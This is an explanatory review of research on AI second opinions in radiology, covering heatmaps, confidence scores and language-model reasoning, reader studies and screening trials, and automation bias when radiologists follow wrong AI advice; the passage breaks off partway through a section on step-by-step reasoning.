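# AI second opinions in radiology: do explanations make radiologists more accurate or only more trusting?

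## What AI second opinions show radiologists and how their effect is tested

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms. Many now use software that analyses the same image and produces an output, such as a flag on a suspicious spot, a score or a suggested diagnosis. That output is an AI second opinion as long as the radiologist makes the final decision, even though some tools show it before the radiologist has formed a view. Most of these tools are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled images and don't show why one image scores high and another low. Developers therefore add explanations, meaning any information on the screen, beyond the advice itself, about why the tool gave that advice or how certain the advice is. Transparency is the broader term for providing explanations or facts about the tool's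 track record.

### One chest X-ray

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker with a cough has a chest X-ray. The radiologist first reads the film unaided and is ready to call it normal. She then switches on the software, which flags a possible nodule (a small round spot that may or may not be cancer) high in the right lung and marks it with a coloured patch. The end of the first rib often casts a shadow there that looks like a nodule. She looks at the film again, compares it with one from two years earlier, and has to decide whether to send the patient for a CT scan or override the software and report the film as normal.

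In her case the advice came after a first read. Other tools show it alongside the image. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls a tool that gives advice after a first read a second reader, and one that shows it with the image a concurrent reader. It cites several studies in which concurrent reading was quicker but very slightly less accurate.

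When radiologists see an AI's output can make a good deal of difference to how they use it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs, along with AI output on 33 possible findings per image. One group saw the output with the image, and the other saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. They rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. To the researchers' surprise, they also took no longer over the task. Both groups used the same software, so an experiment on explanations has to keep the timing the same across its conditions, or its results will include the effect of timing too.

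### What the software can show

The coloured patch in the example is a heatmap, an overlay that marks the image areas with the most influence on the model's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes heatmaps as the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology. They are often made with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed on everyday photographs of things like cats and dogs (*Grad-CAM*, 2016).

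An image network passes a picture through many layers. Its last convolutional layer, the last one that still keeps track of position, holds a stack of small grids known as feature maps. Each grid has high values wherever some learned visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one answer, say "nodule", and works out how much that score would change if each value in a grid rose slightly. Averaging these changes over the grid gives the grid a single weight:

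α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here y is the score, A^k is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in it. The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero, because only features that push the score up are of interest:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

The software stretches the result to the size of the image and colours it. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell would span 2.5 cm, so the coloured patch can mark a region but is too coarse to show the edge of a nodule. A sensible-looking patch also does not prove that the map accurately reflects the model's computation.

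Another way to make a heatmap is occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*. Their four readers found the maps unintuitive at first. The maps highlighted the border of the breast lesion, while the readers were looking for asymmetry and distortion.

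An annotation is simpler. It is a box, outline or arrow showing where the claimed finding lies. In the example, it would be a circle over the end of the rib. An annotation both supports the flag and saves the radiologist from searching for the finding, so its effects will be hard to interpret. In simulated tools, experts sometimes supply the explanations by hand. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, ran a real detection model on lung CT scans, but two expert radiologists supplied the explanation beside each nodule (its diameter, solidity, margin and location). The participants believed the AI had generated it.

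Other software searches an archive for images that resemble the patient's and shows them with their diagnoses. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* describes a tool that searched 6,542 chest CT scans for matching lung patterns and listed possible diagnoses. Eight radiologists read 108 scans, with half of the readings done using the tool and half without it. Reading time fell by 31.3% with the tool. Accuracy was 42.2% with it and 34.7% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* also reports higher accuracy with a retrieval tool, 53.6% compared with 35.7%, in a much smaller test with three readers.

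Confidence scores are easy to misread, even though they look simpler than other explanations. The tool that Fogliato and colleagues tested showed a percentage for every finding and a red triangle from 60% upwards, and they warned their readers that the percentage might not be a true frequency. Ewals and colleagues instead printed a positive predictive value beside each "malignant" label, which is the share of such labels that prove correct. At the tool's highest confidence level this was 0.38, so a nodule with that label was still more likely to be benign than malignant. "Benign" labels were right at least 94% of the time even at low confidence. Aktas and colleagues add that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and they describe separate methods for estimating reliability, such as comparing the predictions of several independently trained models.

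Language models can supply written reasoning. For the chest X-ray, this might be a paragraph that mentions the smoking history, describes the spot and gives reasons for reading it as a nodule rather than a rib shadow. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to produce answers in three formats. One gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation (63 words on average), one listed five candidate diagnoses with a short justification for each (209 words), and one gave step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis (189 words).

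Radiologists can also be shown a tool's track record, which covers how often it errs and on what sort of case, rather than any particular patient. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study about a chest X-ray tool, one doctor wanted to know "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity" before trusting it, and another was reassured by a briefing on its performance. Ewals and colleagues included such information in a tutorial that took radiologists through an obvious cancer, some false alarms and some misses before they began.

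### Counting right and wrong answers

The network that Jungmann and colleagues built provides an example for defining the doctor's two terms. They tested it on 200 breast lesions graded 4 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a breast image is and assigning the next step. Grade 4 means suspicious enough to justify a biopsy. Biopsies had shown that 99 of the lesions were malignant and 101 were benign.

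Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or tool classifies as positive. The network's sensitivity was 76%, so it detected about 75 of the 99 cancers and missed about 24. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader or tool classifies as negative. The network's specificity was 70%, so it classified about 71 of the 101 benign lesions correctly and raised false alarms on about 30.

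Both figures depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. With a lower cut-off, the network would catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The network had an AUC of 0.80.

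Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when disease is rare. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings in the dog X-rays were present. A reader who marked all 1,320 absent would have been 93% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero.

### Kinds of study

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions and their readings are checked against a reference diagnosis. That diagnosis is more certain in some studies than in others. Jungmann and colleagues used biopsy results, and Ewals and colleagues chose scans with five years of follow-up on record. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed with one another only weakly.

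*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of detection software, describes the usual study design. Several readers each read many cases, ideally all the same ones, with and without the tool. If the tool is a second reader, one session is enough, because researchers can record the radiologist's answer both before and after the advice appears. A concurrent tool needs a crossover design, in which each reader works under every condition in separate sessions. The FDA recommends a gap (washout) of at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the cases. Because a crossover compares each reader with themselves, a study with a handful of radiologists can detect a fairly small effect. The alternative is to put different readers in different groups, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Memory is then not a problem, but one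 group may contain better radiologists, and only a larger number of readers makes that unlikely.

Reader studies also include a much higher proportion of disease than radiologists see in the clinic. Half of the lesions in the breast study were malignant. The FDA accepts this enrichment as practical but cautions that it will probably change how readers perform. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images has a different threshold for suspicion from one who sees it in a few images per thousand.

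A vignette experiment simplifies the task further, to a short written case and a few selected images. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of the three GPT-4 formats or to no AI support. Each participant saw 20 cases, each with a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or magnetic resonance images, and gave a free-text diagnosis. Short cases make it feasible to recruit a hundred radiologists, where a hospital-based study might recruit ten or twenty. But the task is less realistic, because in practice a radiologist scrolls through an entire scan and has to find the abnormality first.

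Trials in live practice measure what patients actually gain. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a breast-screening trial in which software checked mammograms that two radiologists had already cleared and sent the suspicious ones to an arbitrator. This led to 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers being found per 1,000 women, and such small numbers help explain why these trials need tens of thousands of examinations. Researchers can't ethically give radiologists deliberately wrong advice in real care, so they mostly use reader studies to test what radiologists do when the tool errs.

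### Trust, confidence and reliance

Researchers use "trust" for several different measurements. One is reported trust, which is how much radiologists say they trust the tool in a questionnaire. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 of 47 respondents said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 18 were uncertain. Ratings of a tool's usefulness are related but different, since a radiologist can find a tool useful for double-checking without trusting it much.

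Confidence is how sure radiologists are of their own diagnosis, not how much they trust the tool. Reliance is whether their final answer follows the tool's advice. Ewals and colleagues recorded both and found that seeing the AI's output changed radiologists' confidence more often than their answers. Across 140 readings, radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported 27 times, while their confidence in the nodules they had already found changed 82 times, usually upwards.

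Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If the radiologist in the example orders a CT scan because of the flag and the spot turns out to be the end of a rib, that is over-reliance. If she dismisses the flag and the spot turns out to be a tumour, that is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence, makes over-reliance more likely. The *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* review places it at one end of a scale, with aversion to algorithms at the other. Spitzer and colleagues measured reliance as adherence, the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, and counted the rest as overriding. However, a radiologist might have given the matching diagnosis without the model's advice.

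### The question

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to keep the advice the same, for example by comparing readings of the chest X-ray with a flag to readings of the same X-ray with the same flag plus a heatmap. Many studies make a different comparison. The retrieval experiments compared a tool with no tool, so they cannot separate the value of seeing similar cases from the value of getting a suggestion at all. Even in the vignette experiment, the advice varied a little, because GPT-4 was right on 15 of the 20 cases in its plain format and on 16 when it reasoned step by step.

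Researchers have found support for three answers. The first is that explanations make radiologists more accurate by letting them check the advice against the image and their own knowledge. The second is that explanations make radiologists follow advice more often, whether or not it is right. The third is that an explanation can change radiologists' reported trust in a tool without changing their accuracy, or the reverse. The same explanation could support the first answer when the software is right and the second when it is wrong.

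## How AI advice changes radiologists' accuracy before explanations are considered

An explanation comes with a piece of advice, so it adds to or subtracts from the advice's own effect on accuracy. Researchers have measured the effect of advice in large trials in screening programmes, which compare reading with and without AI, and in smaller experiments, which deliberately include wrong advice and record how many radiologists follow it. AI advice looks safe in the trials but dangerous in the experiments, and these findings can both be right.

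### Trials in live practice

The largest trial is MASAI, in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the mammogram, according to Lund University's account of the trial, which gave the radiologists a simple kind of explanation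 along with the advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarizes the three sets of results from MASAI. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a relative increase of 29%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups, while radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. Reading workload fell by 44.2%, about what one would expect if nearly nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two.

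The final analysis compared interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (roughly 93). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did, because the upper limit is below 1.20. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

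Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers count as misses here, so the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from extra detections, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found more than two years later. Others might never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that overdiagnosis is not the likely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

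MASAI tested a way of organising a screening programme, so it can't show how much an individual radiologist improves with AI on the screen. Every woman in the control group had two readers, while most women in the AI group had one. Some of the benefit may have come from using the software to select which images got a second reader. A programme can benefit even when radiologists don't see the advice as they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach performed better than conventional reading.

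A trial of chest X-rays comes closer to measuring the effect on individual radiologists. Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 10,476 adults attending health check-ups at one hospital to have their X-rays read with or without a commercial AI detection tool. One of three experienced radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI group, the tool's results appeared in the radiologists' routine viewer. Radiologists were more than twice as likely to detect an actionable nodule, meaning one suspicious enough to need follow-up, when they had the tool, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI More Than Doubles the Sensitivity Rate for Lung-RADS Category 4 Nodules*. The rate of false referrals did not rise, according to *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. However, the radiologists knew when they had AI support, which may have affected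 how carefully they looked.

Neither trial varied the explanation or reported a measure of trust. The reported results cover cancers, nodules, recalls and workload. A trial comparing two explanations would probably have to be even larger, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

Reader studies don't always find the same benefit. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI assistance on any outcome for junior or senior radiologists.

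### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists already had problems with wrong prompts from computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that also marked mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes studies of this software. In a large screening study by Fenton and colleagues, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal images, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. In another experiment, incorrect prompts caused readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

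In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues used a pretend AI system to test the effect of wrong advice. The system suggested a BI-RADS category for each of 50 mammograms, and 27 radiologists then gave their own. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | Average over the 40 cases (calculated) | Average if 10% of advice were wrong (calculated) |
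|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 75.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 78.6% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong, but almost none when it was right. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time.

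The last two columns come from a simple weighted average:

accuracy with AI = q × a_right + (1 − q) × a_wrong

Here q is the share of cases in which the advice is right, and a_right and a_wrong are the readers' accuracy with right and wrong advice. In the experiment q was 0.7. With a more accurate tool q would be higher, and if the readers behaved the same way, they would be much more accurate overall while still following most of the tool's mistakes. A live trial can therefore show a benefit even if its radiologists are as prone to automation bias as these were.

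The experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. All the readings used the pretend AI, so help from correct advice may account for some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists. The scoring also counted any incorrect BI-RADS category as an error, however close to the correct one. The difference between the groups was clearest when the suggested category was too high. In practice, that error leads more to unnecessary tests than to missed cancers. On Dratsch and colleagues' scale of bias towards suggestions that were too high, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

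The pretend system also had a heatmap, which appears in the screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). So radiologists made these errors even though the system offered a kind of explanation. But the experiment had no version without the heatmap, so it's impossible to tell whether the heatmap made the errors more or less common. The researchers also asked the radiologists how accurate they thought the AI was, which is close to a measure of trust. Dratsch told RSNA that possible safeguards include showing the probability of each output and teaching users about the system's reasoning, but the experiment tested neither.

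In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that outlined suspicious regions and scored each out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

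With the tool, the readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. But the readers did better on the tool's false alarms, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when unaided, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the scores gave useful information even though the marks were wrong.

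Eye-tracking cameras recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. That change is small beside a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so it may explain little of the fall. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' conference abstract reports the shorter fixations for false alarms, but AuntMinnie's account of the journal article reports them for missed cancers.

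An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found a benefit from what may be the same habit. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the tool has marked the right place, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention. A heatmap that explains only flagged findings can't help radiologists notice a cancer the tool didn't flag.

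The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be, so the fall to 39% is not an estimate of what would happen in ordinary screening. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limitations that the researchers acknowledge, including the use of one company's software and readers with little experience of AI. Readers with more practice might learn to keep searching the unmarked areas, or they might depend on the marks even more.

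### Residents and their confidence

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT to write 15 imaginary breast cases, each in two versions that differed only in whether the AI's estimate of cancer risk was suitable or misleading. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors training to be radiologists, each saw one version of every case. Residents early in their training chose the right next step 77.3% of the time with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

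The advanced residents resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, but the residents' task was easier. Their cases were written descriptions without images, so the important findings were already stated. The misleading estimates also differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points, which would make many of them look odd to someone who knew the subject.

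Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also asked the residents to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, a measure of trust in a particular piece of advice. The median rating among advanced residents was 5 for suitable estimates and 1 for misleading ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents. The early-stage residents had some doubts about the misleading estimates but often followed them.

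In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed real mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later they assessed them again, this time with their earlier answers and the output of a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and rated the level of suspicion. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 readings (9.7%), moving closer to the category chosen by two experts in 131 and further away in 80. Exact agreement with the experts rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, which was not statistically significant. But at the threshold that usually leads to a biopsy, the share of the experts' suspicious cases that the residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms.

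Confidence changed more than the categories did. The share of readings in which residents rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while their exact agreement with the experts barely changed. In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence rating, and in 271 of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. However, the study had no group that took a second look without AI, and a second look alone might have raised confidence.

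### Combining a probability with one's own reading

Real AI tools often produce a probability, and a radiologist has to decide how much to let it change her judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with only the X-ray, or with the X-ray plus AI probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible abnormality, they gave their own probability and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined judgement of five chest specialists.

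The AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%. Offering some of the radiologists a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the effect of AI.

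The benefits and harms of AI advice cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

Most of the radiologists had a good opinion of the tool. Of those who answered the final survey, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. The tool was accurate, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to whether the advice was helping.

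Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment to study who benefits from AI. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' probability on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all abnormalities, the effect of AI on a radiologist's error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit.

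Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more from AI either. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases by chance will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI, and one who does well by chance will probably do worse. Comparing first-round scores with later improvement therefore makes AI seem most useful to weaker radiologists. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. The apparent link between skill and benefit was then no longer statistically significant.

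The size of the AI's errors did predict how much radiologists gained from seeing its probabilities. They gained more when the probabilities were closer to the specialists' judgement. This fits the experiments on wrong advice, although Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gave some protection. Both findings can be true, since experience might help with glaring errors but make little difference to the smaller errors of a real tool.

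To work out why good advice failed to help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score is if the abnormality is present than if it's absent. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own reading (d = 1), and would count only what the AI adds to that reading. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, they gave the AI too little weight (b was lower than d) and treated its evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

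Invented numbers for the 60-year-old smoker's X-ray can show how these two mistakes combine. Suppose the shadow near the first rib makes the radiologist think a nodule is as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. The AI then gives a score that is generally four times as likely when there is a nodule as when there isn't. If she treats this as independent evidence, her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the AI's score came largely from the same shadow. Among patients with that shadow, the score might be only 1.5 times as likely when there is a nodule, so the correct odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If she treats the score as independent but gives it only half its proper weight (b = 0.5), she arrives at 2 to 1, or 67%, which is still too high.

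This helps reconcile Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave AI too little weight with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that radiologists followed it into error. A radiologist can give AI too little weight in general and still be misled when it adds nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, but that many more would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

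An explanation might help with that. In the example, a heatmap centred on the end of the rib could show the radiologist that the AI's score is based on a shadow she has already accounted for. The radiologists in this experiment saw only the probabilities, so it is unknown whether they would have used a heatmap this way or taken it as another reason to believe the AI.

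## The case that explanations improve diagnostic accuracy

A heatmap on the smoker's X-ray could give the radiologist a reason to doubt the flag or to take it seriously, depending on whether it covers the end of the rib. More generally, the case for explanations is that a reader who sees the grounds for a piece of advice can compare them with the image and with what she knows, so she accepts more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

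*Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's German-language press release about the vignette experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, gives the researchers' own account. Boj Friedrich Hoppe of the university hospital argues that doctors need to see which clues favour a diagnosis and where the uncertainties lie, so a plausible-sounding answer isn't enough. His colleague Stefan Feuerriegel says a good AI answer is "not only correct, but checkable".

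If explanations help radiologists judge an AI's advice, radiologists who see them should follow right advice more often, and wrong advice less often, than those who see the same advice alone. A faulty explanation should also make them suspicious. But explanations might instead make all advice more convincing, which would also raise accuracy when the tool is usually right. So it matters whether radiologists respond better to right advice, wrong advice or both.

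### Whether checking is worth the effort

An explanation can only help in this way if people check it. In many earlier experiments outside radiology they apparently didn't, because they agreed with a wrong AI about as often with an explanation as without one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason. It concludes that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. In its five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

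A simple way to write this idea is that a reader checks the advice when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the harm the error would do, and c is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers c or raises d. A heatmap does both if it marks only the end of a rib, but neither if it vaguely covers a third of the lung. A page of text may even raise c.

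Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A radiologist can see which shadow the software has marked and still not know whether it's a nodule. Checking also takes knowledge. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which clinicians caught a language model's errors while non-experts deferred to it. That is mildly encouraging for radiologists, who are experts at the task.

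### Annotated brain scans

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested annotations on head CT scans. To decide whether patients had bleeding inside the skull, 125 participants from ten countries each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction alone, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

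*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, 75 were other doctors or trainees, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If a reader would get 80% of those scans right unaided (odds of 4 to 1), multiplying the odds by 1.84 gives 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

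This odds ratio doesn't isolate the annotations, because it compares annotated advice with no advice. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. In the example, readers would gain 8 percentage points on the 40 scans with correct advice, but a 32-point drop on the ten scans with wrong advice would cancel that gain. Sensitivity fell by about that much in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment when the tool missed a cancer.

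Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance, which is the more useful finding here. Readers can reject correct advice only if they have received some, so the comparison must be with plain advice, and the finding supports the first half of the argument. Annotated advice also improved performance, especially on the more difficult scans with bleeding. A mark showing where to look would help most on those scans, whether or not it also gave readers a reason to believe the AI. The finding leaves open whether annotations helped readers reject wrong advice.

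The researchers also conclude that under-reliance harmed diagnosis more than over-reliance did. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in several specialties, suggests the same.

The mix of cases may explain part of this, though. With 40 right suggestions and ten wrong ones, readers had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice. If they rejected 10% of the right suggestions and followed 30% of the wrong ones, they would wrongly reject four and wrongly follow three, even though they erred on wrong suggestions at three times the rate. Real tools are often right more than 80% of the time, so rejected good advice could make up an even larger share of errors in practice.

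It's harder to say how much of this applies to radiologists. Three in five participants weren't radiologists, and the average age was 28.5. If the less expert group averaged 25, the radiologists would have averaged about 34, so many of them were probably early in their careers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in an earlier chest X-ray experiment led by Gaube, annotated advice gave radiologists only a slight, not statistically significant gain.

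Readers were more confident in their diagnoses with correct annotated advice than with no AI (regression coefficient 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.22). They also rated annotated advice more useful than plain advice (0.12, 0.04 to 0.20), most clearly among the less expert readers. This rating is the only figure Yesil gives that compares annotated with plain advice, and it measures opinion rather than accuracy. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

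### A heatmap with and without certainty

The earlier breast-lesion study by Jungmann and colleagues suggested that the type of explanation may matter. Its four readers became 2.8% more accurate when they saw a heatmap with a measure of the network's certainty, but did not improve when they saw the heatmap alone.

This result counts against the argument about checking, because the heatmap is the part that shows the grounds for the advice. A reader can use a certainty score to decide how much weight to give the advice without looking at the lesion again. The heatmap may have failed because it highlighted different features from the ones the readers were looking for. With only four readers, the study can't settle the matter, but it suggests that an explanation has to be in terms the radiologist already uses.

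### Step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning can use those terms. Spitzer and colleagues took their 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles, and removed the multiple-choice options. Of the 101 radiologists, 24 had no AI support, 24 saw GPT-4's short answer, 30 saw its list of five diagnoses and 23 saw its step-by-step reasoning.

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and deposits in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's short answer was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma. Its step-by-step answer was melanoma, with the explanation that long-standing blindness pointed to an old disease in the eye, the mass fitted a tumour there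 and the deposits showed it had spread. Its list had metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma.

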